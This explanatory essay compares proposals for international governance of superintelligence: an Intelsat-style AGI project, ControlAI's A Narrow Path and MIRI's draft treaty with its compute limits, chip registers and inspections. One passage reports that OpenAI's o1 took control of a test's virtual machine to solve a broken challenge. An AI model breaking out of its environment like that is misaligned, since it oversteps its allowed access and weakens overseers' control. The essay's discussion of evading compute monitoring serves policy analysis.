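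The reward for China is small. Half of the 10% reserve would go to all countries equally and half by population, which would give China a little under 1% of the equity. It could buy more, but even if it bought the whole 23% on sale, the nine founders could outvote it with their 67%. The trade penalty would most hurt countries without their own AI industry, which are the least able to race. It would hurt China more once AGI had transformed the economy, but by then the race would be over. The promise about sovereignty is also weak, because a country without superintelligence could not force a country that had it to keep the promise. Forethought acknowledges that fear of a world government might drive outsiders to steal models, cut corners on safety or attack data centres.

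The narrower ban on training would ease some of these fears, since outsiders could still use and build many kinds of advanced AI. But if the safety work takes decades, as Scher and colleagues expect, a lead of a few months would be too short, and China would have to stop as well.

### Doubts and a rival design

MacAskill has become more hesitant about the plan since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up AI research only modestly, which would make a monopoly less urgent, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. He also worries about bureaucracy, the concentration of power and how unusual the arrangement would be. He calls the details "almost certainly off-base" and does not currently plan to develop the plan further. He is more confident that someone should prepare a good design, in case a crisis suddenly makes governments want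 one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to leave development to companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that people around the world buy shares in one or more AI companies, which would operate under stronger corporate governance and government rules. *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, a forum post, rates the willingness of today's leading players to accept an Intelsat for AGI as "low", and two versions of Bostrom's model as "medium" and "medium-high". Some of those ratings are Bostrom's and others are the post's own, and none comes from asking the companies. They still reflect a real difference, because Bostrom's model would let existing owners keep their businesses. But shareholders would have to restrain a company that might become more powerful than its government, and that danger led Forethought to prefer governments.

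A more basic objection, from a reader of the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, is that it might be impossible to keep the technology from spreading beyond a multinational project, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. MacAskill's answer is very strong security and a small group of founding countries, most of which already share secrets. Each country that buys in later would make the technology harder to contain.

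### If the United States leaves or takes over

Unlike MAGIC, this plan names its main backer and sets out who would own what. It also offers reasons the United States might agree, since the project would entrench American dominance, secure foreign talent and chips, and share the cost with other countries. If the United States refused, its allies could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, sell it to China instead or build a competing project. MacAskill grants that governments would come nowhere near making such threats today, but expects this to change if leaders come to believe that AGI is close and could leave them powerless. He thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. In that case, cost sharing would be the main attraction, and it is hard to see why they would shut down their own companies' frontier research for that.

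Once the project had built AGI, the United States might seize the data centres on its territory. To guard against this, MacAskill proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt its models' weights and divide them among the founders, using a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, so that six of the nine founders would have to agree before the weights could be recovered.

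Both safeguards have gaps. MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the kill switches, and suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. The other founders could not then destroy the American chips. Splitting the weights protects a stored model, but a computer has to decrypt a model to run it. Once the founders had agreed to run a model in an American data centre, its security would depend on the hardware and the guards there. The draft treaty contains neither safeguard.

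The draft also has no rules for withdrawal. If the United States left, it would probably keep the contracted companies, their staff and half of the chips. The other eight founders would have supplied only about a sixth of the money, though they could still cut off supplies of chip-making equipment. Forethought notes that the United States could stop depending on that equipment once it owned enough chips to develop AGI.

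## A twenty-year ban followed by new institutions: A Narrow Path

In 2024 ControlAI, a non-profit organisation that Miotti founded, published *A Narrow Path*, which puts the ban first and leaves the joint laboratory until later. In phase 0, countries would pass laws and set up regulators to keep anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. *A Narrow Path* uses that figure partly so that each measure can be tested against it. In phase 1, countries would create international institutions so that rivalry between them did not undo the ban. In phase 2, researchers would learn to measure and predict intelligence, then build powerful AI that people could control. None of the phases aims at superintelligence, and the plan would end with a stable ban and slow, controlled progress.

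The plan's predecessor, a treaty drafted in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as MAGIC's, and require states to regulate those above 10²¹. It would ban possession and use as well as development, so members could not have kept GPT-4. It would also prohibit AGI and superintelligence regardless of compute. But the draft counts only 32-bit operations, while developers commonly train in 16-bit arithmetic, so on a literal reading much modern training would escape the limits. Members would only promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency, which would check compliance, adjust the limits, do its own research, and perhaps lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build such AI safely. In the meantime, states would report suspected offenders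 to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto. The treaty would take effect once two states ratified it, and a member could leave on six months' notice by declaring that its supreme interests were in jeopardy.

### What national laws would forbid

Besides superintelligence, phase 0 would prohibit AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of its environment, and "unbounded" AI. Miotti explained why in an interview with the Future of Life Institute soon after publication, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Nobody can yet say at what point a system becomes superintelligent, so a ban on superintelligence alone would be hard to apply. An AI that could improve itself or leave its environment would also get around any other limit a government set.

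The ban on AI improving AI applies only to what A Narrow Path calls "found systems", such as ChatGPT, which developers produce by mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand. Miotti's example of a clear breach was GPT-4 helping "considerably" to develop GPT-5. People could still improve AI themselves, and could use AI to transcribe an AI company's meetings or to design chips. Courts would settle borderline cases. The exemption for chip design leaves one indirect way for AI to speed up AI research.

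Miotti used o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024, to illustrate the danger of an AI system breaking out of its environment. OpenAI had given o1 a faulty computer security challenge that could not be solved as intended. The model gained control of the virtual machine running the test, started a new copy of the challenge and solved that. It crossed a boundary, though it never left the server. Under the plan, a company would have to show that its models could not do this. A company that could neither remove nor constrain the ability could not keep the model. A strict regulator might therefore have withdrawn o1, which was already on sale.

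A system is unbounded if its developer cannot say in advance what it will and will not be able to do. Engineers calculate how much weight a bridge can bear before they build it, whereas AI companies sometimes discover what a model can do a year after training it. Bounds are easy to set on narrow systems. A model that was trained only on medical images and can output only text will not hack a computer, and AlphaFold can only predict the structures of proteins. Miotti thinks developers could also set bounds on general systems, for example by proving that a model had learned nothing about chemistry and so could not help to make a chemical weapon. He admits that nobody has yet done this. Until somebody does, the rule would keep many general-purpose models off the market, or regulators would have to accept weaker evidence than engineers provide for bridges.

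### Licences and the limit on data centres

Developers would need a licence from a national regulator to train models above certain amounts of compute. Because better algorithms can make a small model powerful, regulators would also compare AI systems with people who do paid work remotely, and would treat a system that outperformed them as having crossed a compute threshold. This second test addresses a weakness of MAGIC's limit, which didn't depend on what a model could do. But the test comes late, because regulators can run it only on a model that already exists.

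The regulator could stop a training run or a whole project, revoke licences permanently, have individuals prosecuted and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. Cloud companies would have to check who their customers were and be able to shut down the computing they provide. One reader of the forum version of *A Narrow Path* worried that a company would hesitate to order a shutdown because of the cost, and suggested giving that power to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly.

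A later ControlAI brief for national lawmakers keeps the licences and most of the penalties. Its prohibitions would apply even to models too small to need a licence. The brief presents these prohibitions as the "unacceptable risk thresholds" that governments promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to identify, so a government could describe the ban as keeping an existing promise. The British version describes a licence for companies that build applications on someone else's approved model. Approval would be automatic unless the application made the model significantly more capable, so most businesses that use AI would notice little change.

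The plan would also limit the total computing power of each data centre, to slow any breakout. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti said a low enough limit would force an offender to smuggle in chips and then train for years, and that governments could impose the limit without new technology.

The breakout time is the compute the forbidden model needs divided by the speed of the data centre. Suppose the limit were equivalent to 10,000 H100 chips, which perform 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at half their peak speed. A secret run as large as the one for Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, would take less than eight months. Better algorithms would reduce the compute needed, so they would shorten the breakout time just as extra chips would. Nobody can say which limit would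 guarantee years of warning, because the amount of compute superintelligence would take is unknown.

An offender could also spread a training run across many data centres, each below the limit. Miotti replied that this is inefficient, because chips in different places exchange data slowly, and that other countries should punish a state that tried it. He accepted that limits on training do not cover the extra computing power some models use when answering questions, which is a challenge for the plan and one reason it does not rely on compute alone.

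### Would the ban catch most useful AI?

In a forum discussion of *A Narrow Path*, the ban on AI improving AI drew the sharpest objection. One reader argued that the ban would prevent few dangers that the other prohibitions did not already cover, and that governments would find it too unpopular to adopt unless they made it too weak to matter. The reader preferred a less burdensome plan that kept the other prohibitions and relied more on responding to events.

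The authors replied that the definition of found systems makes the rule much less burdensome, because it covers a very small share of all activity involving AI and leaves most harmless software alone. The reader asked whether it did not also cover "nearly all useful AI systems today", including ChatGPT, since developers find the weights of all of them by optimisation, and said that if so, the rule was still onerous.

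The reader was right about the definition. Although most software is not a found system, as A Narrow Path says, nearly everything people now call "AI" is one. But the rule forbids only one use of these systems, so a bank or a hospital could go on using ChatGPT. The burden would fall on AI companies, which Miotti acknowledged were already using their own models to speed up their engineers in 2024. By 2026 he was accusing the leading companies of cutting people out of AI development altogether. The rule has therefore become harder to adopt, and the danger it addresses has grown for the same reason. Its effect would depend largely on how courts interpreted the word "considerably", and companies would go on developing models in the meantime.

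Another forum reader thought the plan's main weakness was that regulators cannot easily block better algorithms by watching large data centres, because those algorithms come from small experiments and ideas. A ban on AI doing AI research partly addresses this, but inspectors would find it much harder to check than the size of a data centre.

### Phase 0 in China

According to Longterm Wiki, the AI safety research organisation Apart Research ran a hackathon on ControlAI's policies that included attempts to find weaknesses in *A Narrow Path*. One participant examined how phase 0 would work in China.

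*A Narrow Path* calls for national regulators to have "adequate independence from political decision-making". Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party, and the participant thought they would come under pressure to overlook small breaches until a laboratory was close to superintelligence. A treaty should therefore require competence and openness to inspection instead of independence. There is a precedent in China's nuclear power industry, whose regulators sit inside Party-led ministries but work alongside IAEA inspectors.

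Local officials are another weak point, because they gain from growth and investment. When China's central government tried to reduce air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. They stopped only when the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials might shield a successful AI laboratory in the same way. The laboratory could also train several models just below the threshold and merge them into a much more capable one. A regulator who relied on the company's paperwork would miss this.

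The participant's most serious concern was that China might leave the agreement. China has a reason to comply while it needs foreign chips, but that reason will fade as it learns to make its own. *A Narrow Path* mostly waits until phase 1 to address the risk that states will abandon the ban, and by then China may need less from the other members. A proposal from the red-team exercise was to offer incentives from the start, such as access to advanced chips with built-in controls, senior roles in joint projects and a share of the profits from safe AI.

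These are analogies from other industries, and no country has yet tried to enforce an AI ban. Some of the problems are also not specific to China. Any laboratory could merge small models, and the United States already depends less on others for AI than China does, so it would lose less by leaving. The participant accepted that the United States and its companies might be the bigger obstacle at present. But the criticism of the order of the plan's steps applies to both countries, because a government that bans its own companies' most advanced work needs to know immediately what its rivals will do.

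### The commission and GUARD

Phase 1 would divide the international work between a laboratory and an inspectorate, the International AI Safety Commission, which would resemble the IAEA. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the commission would monitor stocks of computing power, check that each country had a licensing system and enforced the prohibitions, and help countries monitor one another. Later it could use chips that check whether a training run has a valid licence. Researchers were still working on prototypes in 2024, and Miotti did not want to wait for the chips.

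Member states would enforce the commission's rules. Miotti imagined that "some countries" would start the system, then monitor and sanction those that broke its rules. This does not settle how to force a nuclear power to comply, which he called "quite tricky". He said that the alternative to cooperation is war, and took this as a reason to try cooperation first. That is a good reason, but if China or the United States refused, the commission could threaten only economic penalties.

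As evidence that rivals can agree, Miotti cited nuclear arms control, the treaty banning biological weapons, and the bans on human cloning in the United States, China and Russia. Cloning is the most encouraging example because governments gave up a technology with possible economic and military uses. They also acted before an industry had grown around it, which is no longer possible with AI.

Altman and his co-authors objected in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime. Miotti replies that the more widely powerful AI spreads, the more surveillance governments will need to control it, so restricting it early would protect privacy better than waiting. To limit that spread, he would also bar companies from publishing the weights of sufficiently powerful models, which terrorists and hostile states could then use. This argument is persuasive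 as long as dangerous AI needs large data centres. Once it needs only a few chips, a ban would require the surveillance that Altman and his co-authors feared.

The laboratory, GUARD (the Global Unit for AI Research and Development), is the successor to MAGIC. Its staff would do the riskiest and potentially most useful research, which private companies could not do. They would work under security like that of a national defence programme, and members would receive the results once GUARD had proved them safe. Governments could also pursue their ambitions jointly through GUARD, which would give them less reason to start national projects that might breach the ban by accident or on purpose.

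The interviewer asked whether a country like Nigeria could count on those benefits, given that much of what GUARD discovered could also be used as a weapon. Miotti agreed that misuse would remain a problem even if people could fully control the AI. A more powerful successor to AlphaFold might help someone design a new pathogen. GUARD might therefore release some results only to member governments and withhold others entirely, so the benefits would become less certain as the research became more powerful.

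One forum reader suggested that GUARD sell shares and paid access to its models to make the plan more attractive to the industry. This would help fund the laboratory, but it would also give GUARD's owners a reason to release models sooner. Freedom from commercial pressure is one of the main arguments for a public laboratory.

### A science of intelligence

In phase 2, researchers would try to learn to measure and predict intelligence, as earlier scientists did with temperature. People once compared hot and cold water by hand, and only later built instruments and theories that let them predict how heat would behave. AI researchers cannot yet predict which abilities extra computing power will produce, or when. Miotti wants a measure that would let them find the level at which AI could overpower people and then stop well below it, as engineers build a margin of safety into a bridge.

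He would start by giving AI systems the same tasks as remote workers and recording where the systems failed. Most existing tests only rank AI systems against one another, and developers soon learn to beat the tests. Comparing AI systems with people would be more informative, but it might not yield a single scale, because a system can be far better than people at programming and worse at running a shop. The danger may also depend more on a few abilities than on the average. If intelligence has no single scale, states would have to keep the phase 0 prohibitions long after the 20 years ended.

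### From the plan to a campaign

By 2026 ControlAI was campaigning for a simpler measure. On 24 June, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) called for a treaty that countries would enforce on a "trust but verify" basis. Miotti began with Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had withheld from wide release that April because it could carry out cyberattacks. The US government had responded with voluntary reviews of new models and export controls. Miotti thought these measures dealt with AI as a weapon that people use, whereas a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives.

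Miotti argued that states could verify a ban because advanced chips come from a few companies and data centres are hard to hide. A large data centre can use as much power as a small city, and the Federation of American Scientists mapped the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from free satellite images. These images can show that a data centre exists, but not what its owner is training there. Miotti also warned that within a few years the necessary resources might become too small to monitor.

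*A Narrow Path* proposes that the United States prohibit superintelligence at home and then work with other countries on a treaty. Each member would enforce the treaty in its own territory. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence, the members could respond with export controls, sanctions and intelligence sharing.

The article mentions neither the commission nor GUARD, and assigns no task to any international body. It also drops the 20-year period, the compute limits and the promise to share benefits. An opinion article has little room for institutions, so ControlAI may still want them. But it was now asking governments to support a treaty that the members enforce themselves, which is easier to explain and to join than the 2024 plan. Without an inspectorate, each member would have to rely on its own intelligence services to judge whether the others were complying. The United States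 and China could do that to some extent, but most other countries would have to rely on what one of those two told them.

ControlAI's cause had gained support by then. Miotti wrote that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada had warned of an extinction-level threat and called for binding limits, "up to a ban". That wording lets people who want something milder than a ban sign too. In late 2025 a separate call for a prohibition attracted signatures from leading scientists and from American political figures as far apart as Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. These signatures are evidence that the idea appeals across party lines, but they do not commit any government to an inspectorate or to funding one.

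In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". By then, bills in both the United States and Britain sought a ban, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

### The Sanders bill

On 23 September 2026, the day Miotti's article appeared in TIME, the American senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill, which was still a proposal two months later, attempts the national first step that both *A Narrow Path* and Miotti's June article call for. If it passed, it would bind the companies that now lead the field, but Chinese developers could carry on unless their own government stopped them.

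In November the libertarian magazine Reason criticized the bill's definition of what it would ban. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit, so the bill would punish companies for present products because of what future ones might do.

Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path* has the same difficulty, since Miotti's example of an AI crossing a forbidden boundary was a model already being sold. People who think these traits are early signs of superintelligence will want to hurry because current products already have them, while those who think current AI is mostly useful and manageable will think a ban gives up a lot for an uncertain benefit. A narrower definition would answer Reason's objection, but it would take effect only after a company had come closer to building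 the superintelligence that the law is meant to prevent.

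## A halt led by the United States and China: MIRI's draft agreement

The agreement that MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted in November 2025 bases its bans on quantities inspectors can count, mainly chips and calculations. This avoids much of the difficulty of defining superintelligence before it exists, which a law like the Sanders bill has to do. Scher and colleagues do define superintelligence, as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but no regulator could safely test a system for that. They therefore add a presumption that anyone who trains AI beyond the agreement's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, even a company that only wants a better translation program.

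The draft has 15 articles, each with precedents from earlier treaties. According to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the draft revises a treaty that the team sketched after members of both houses of the US Congress asked for concrete proposals.

Under Article I, each member would promise not to develop superintelligence, to stop anyone on its territory from doing so, and to forbid work that "materially" advances toward it. Members would also have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against projects in countries outside the agreement. By comparison, the first article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only requires nuclear powers not to pass on their weapons or help others get them. That treaty did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think the world could not survive even one such failure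 with superintelligence.

### Three limits on training

Article IV would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as MAGIC's. It would also ban further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, and require approval and monitoring for any run above 10²² FLOP. The draft would close the 32-bit loophole in Miotti's 2023 treaty by counting the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the number of operations a developer performs.

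The draft agreement would let people keep using existing models but not improve them substantially. Allowing continued use is a concession to what companies have already released. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of these have published weights, so no government could recall them.

Setting a limit below what states already have is unusual but not new. The United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and the United States and the Soviet Union each retired more than 4,000 nuclear warheads under the START treaty of 1991. In both cases the governments owned what they gave up, whereas most advanced AI belongs to companies.

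Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff, where the right response is to brake. It also calls the limits a gamble, because states would be betting that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the methods known when the agreement starts, and that 10²² FLOP is too little even with methods discovered illegally afterwards.

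For a training run between the lower and upper limits, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and officials could examine the model during training and order a pause. According to MIRI, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, so a run of 10²² FLOP would cost roughly $10,000. A Brazilian university might therefore need written permission from two foreign governments for a $10,000 experiment. The agreement would allow exemptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, including some for runs above the upper limit.

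### The sum behind the 16-chip line

These limits only work if somebody knows where the chips are, so the draft covers any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100 chips. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast links between them, or work together over a network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

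The line comes from how long 16 chips would take to reach the training limits. In 8-bit arithmetic an H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about twice its 16-bit speed. If the chips achieve half of that in practice, their combined speed is

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

At this speed, 10²² FLOP takes about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The upper limit is a hundred times higher, so reaching it takes about 731 days, or two years.

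| Training compute | Rule above this amount | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of existing models | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues conclude that a small, unregistered cluster could break the monitoring rule but could hardly break the main ban. That would take a two-year training run, which is impractically long, and somebody might notice it. The middle row is more worrying because someone with a legal, unregistered cluster could pass the limit on retraining existing models in about ten weeks, and some models with published weights were trained with well over 10²⁴ FLOP.

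People who think the danger begins only beyond today's frontier will find the 16-chip threshold too strict, since 16 chips running at the same speed would need about 1,000 years to match the training run for Grok 4. But loosening it would give up the safety margin that the 10²⁴ limit is meant to provide. A stricter threshold would be harder to enforce, and MIRI already doubts that inspectors could reliably monitor clusters of 16.

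### Finding the chips

Article V gives each member 120 days to find every covered cluster, enter it in a register and bring it into a declared facility. Members would then update the register at least every 90 days, and would need approval to move any chips. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Small clusters might move to shared buildings, and their owners would use them remotely.

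Under a slower timetable in an appendix to the draft, officials would register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters of between 16 and 100 chips would take up to two years, so many members would miss the deadline in Article V. A cluster of 50 chips could finish a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 234 days, so it could complete three before officials registered it. This gap affects only a small share of the world's AI chips, because most are in a few large facilities, but Scher and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

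Large data centres are easy to find because they use so much power. One H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, and the transmission lines that a large site needs are visible in satellite images. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that none has been converted into a data centre. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. To find small sites, governments would need sales records, interviews with technicians, informers and sting operations. Sales records would miss many chips, since Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

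Miotti called it inefficient to divide a training run among many sites. But Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that recent methods might make this possible at the frontier, and argues that regulators must design rules to catch it. Sixty sites with 16 chips each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days if slow connections caused no delay. The chips would cost around $30 million, which a state or a large company could easily afford. The draft would treat the sites as one illegal cluster, but inspectors would first have to discover that they were connected, and each site would use only as much power as 16 homes.

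*is a pause enforceable new paper out*, a forum post introducing a review of eight verification proposals, asks whether every such policy has a breaking point, a size below which training runs are too small to police. MIRI's own doubts about its draft suggest that this point may be close to the 16-chip threshold.

### Watching new chips and existing models

Preventing a new hidden stock of chips would be easier than finding the old one. Under Article VI, monitors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. There are few factories to watch, because Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Taiwan's status makes it hard to include as a member, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for its nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation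 Treaty, but the IAEA inspects those facilities through an agreement with the United States.

Members could normally buy AI chips from one another. Buying the machines that make chips would require the consent of both the United States and China, because a country might otherwise join, build its own chip factories and then leave.

Article VII covers the use of the registered chips. Inspectors would have to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one. Methods might include cameras, power measurements and repeating a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing existing models to run. Researchers were still investigating this method in July 2026, according to MIRI. If inspectors could not be sure what a facility was doing,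 it would have to switch off.

It is much harder to check that people are not using an existing model for forbidden AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for such use to matter much. Since the agreement would let people keep every model made before it took effect, each year of delay would leave more powerful models in use. Scher and colleagues accept that once developers have trained an AI that can automate much of AI research, states would also have to control its use, with more intrusive monitoring.

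### Why the draft restricts research

To keep better algorithms from undermining the training limits, Article VIII restricts research into training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper. It also covers research into training outside monitored facilities and into designing and making better AI chips. Officials would allow some of this research under monitoring and ban the rest. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

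Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea", but consider them necessary for three reasons. First, steady progress would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous, and they would rather restrict a few researchers than monitor everyone's computer. Second, a single invention could bring years of progress without warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Third, a completely different approach to AI might need so little computing power that a register of chips would not help control it.

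Each member would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in nearby fields and punished violations. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of them critical, which is few enough to track. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and the paper concedes that a few of them could explore a new approach on ordinary hardware. The list of approved techniques would provide a second check, because using an unlisted method in a monitored run would be evidence of illegal research, but this check would miss runs too small to need monitoring.

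Governments have restricted dangerous knowledge before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private company. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. After the Cold War, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, and MIRI's draft could offer AI researchers something similar. But unlike nuclear weapons research, which began inside governments, AI research is largely public and commercial.

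A serious objection is that the restrictions would also slow work on making AI safe. Researchers learn about misalignment by experimenting on capable models, and stronger models might do some of the research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that the first AI systems able to help might be misaligned or not good enough to solve the problem, and they call relying on such systems "an irresponsible gamble". Their draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations but has no general exception for training stronger models to study. The two sides disagree about whether people could control those models well enough to learn from them. If people could, the draft would delay research that might end the halt.

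### Two founders and a technical body

Article III would create an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The council would start with only the United States and China as members, and could add others later. It would set policy and the budget, approve challenge inspections and appoint the Director-General who runs the technical body, all by consensus. Its members would pay the regular budget in shares they agreed on.

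The technical body would do the daily work of keeping the chip register and the list of approved techniques, approving chip transfers, coordinating inspections and testing new models. It could also change many of the agreement's definitions and limits, but either founder could veto its decisions.

If waiting would be a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the training limits, the 16-chip line or the boundaries of restricted research for 30 days. For example, if a researcher published a method that made runs of 10²³ FLOP dangerous, the director could lower the training limit that day, although MIRI adds that the council could object before the 30 days were over. Both founders would have to agree to keep the lower limit after that. Scher and colleagues value this consensus rule because it would make the agreement hard to weaken, but the rule would also make it hard to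 tighten. A founder whose companies gained from the higher limit could bring it back after 30 days by withholding agreement.

The technical body would have far more power over the other members, which could not veto its decisions. They also could not vote on amendments, which would take effect as soon as the council's members agreed. A country like France would therefore join an agreement that two other governments could rewrite. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council would keep the agreement flexible and reflects who leads in AI.

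The technical body would therefore have less power to act on its own than MAGIC would. It would depend on national intelligence agencies for much of its information, on American and Chinese inspectors to approve training, and on member states for any use of force. The commentary still mentions an "International Superintelligence Agency", but none of the articles creates one. They create something closer to a technical secretariat for two powers that would watch each other and jointly supervise everyone else. This is easier for the United States and China to accept, since neither would have to put its spies or soldiers under an international official, but the secretariat could do little if the two countries fell out.

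### Inspecting a founder

Inspectors would already be present at declared facilities, so challenge inspections would matter mainly for undeclared ones. Any member could request an inspection under Article X, and if the council agreed, the inspected state would have to give access within 24 hours. Officials could meanwhile watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country could receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year, and both the inspected state and the requesting state would have to approve the inspectors.

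Because the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The draft takes its inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Under Article XI of the draft, the council also decides whether a state has broken the agreement, so either country could block a finding against itself.

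As a safeguard in this case, Scher and colleagues would instead have each founder run its own intelligence effort against the other. The technical body would also have to give both founders everything it learned, unfiltered. Neither founder would be allowed to hide its activities from the other's satellites or interfere with those satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union made similar promises in their arms control treaties. Scher and colleagues doubt that either government would trust anyone else's verification anyway.

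This would probably work for a large data centre. It might not work for a thousand chips inside a military base, where MIRI admits that foreign intelligence may not reach. By the same calculation as before, a thousand H100s could complete a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than 12 days. Detection would then depend on somebody who works there speaking up. The draft would protect such people from punishment and offer them and their families asylum. But a Chinese engineer who exposed a secret base to the United States, or an American who did the reverse, would be taking an enormous personal risk by trusting a promise from the government that had just broken the agreement.

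### Sanctions and Protective Actions

If one state accused another of a violation, the accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order extra monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

Article XII of the draft agreement would let an individual member take measures to stop someone from building superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, at the extreme, bombing a data centre. The member would need credible evidence and would have to try sanctions and other measures first, except in an emergency. It would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the danger had passed. It could not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to treat such measures as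 aggression or retaliate.

A member could act without the council's approval, since the council would review the action only afterwards. A founder that attacked could also block a finding against itself. Letting each state judge the evidence alone avoids the problem of a deadlocked council, but it risks attacks based on mistakes or ulterior motives. Scher and colleagues argue that states would take such action to protect themselves anyway, and that written rules would deter offenders and help prevent abuse.

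MIRI's paper cites the Stuxnet computer virus, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In both cases, stronger states attacked a country without nuclear weapons. None of the paper's examples involves one nuclear power bombing another, and a promise not to retaliate would be hardest to keep between the United States and China. The threat of force is therefore most credible against the states least able to build superintelligence. Between the two founders, the agreement would depend mainly on each government's belief that superintelligence would kill its own people too.

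MIRI's *The Coalition* finds that comparisons with earlier treaties do not fully explain why states would adopt the agreement or keep to it for decades, and looks instead at military coalitions that rivals formed against a common threat. The comparison fits MIRI's view of superintelligence well. But the best-known coalition of this kind, between the Soviet Union and the Western allies in the Second World War, faced an enemy that was clearly a threat, and it broke up soon after defeating it. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so the founding states could come to disagree about whether it is a threat at all.

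### Countries that stay out or leave

A country outside the agreement might try to build superintelligence, or might attract researchers and companies that wanted to avoid the rules. Under MIRI's draft, members would respond mainly by withholding chips. MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, nobody else could make state-of-the-art chips, and outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out. Members would also block imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement and discourage researchers from moving there. Members would get access to monitored computing clusters, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs.

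MIRI's examples are North Korea, which faced heavy sanctions after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Iran, whose nuclear programme other states have repeatedly sabotaged. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, so it is a poor example for a plan that has to work every time. Denying chips may work better than denying uranium did, because so few companies can make advanced chips. This advantage will shrink as China builds its own supply chain, unless China remains in the agreement.

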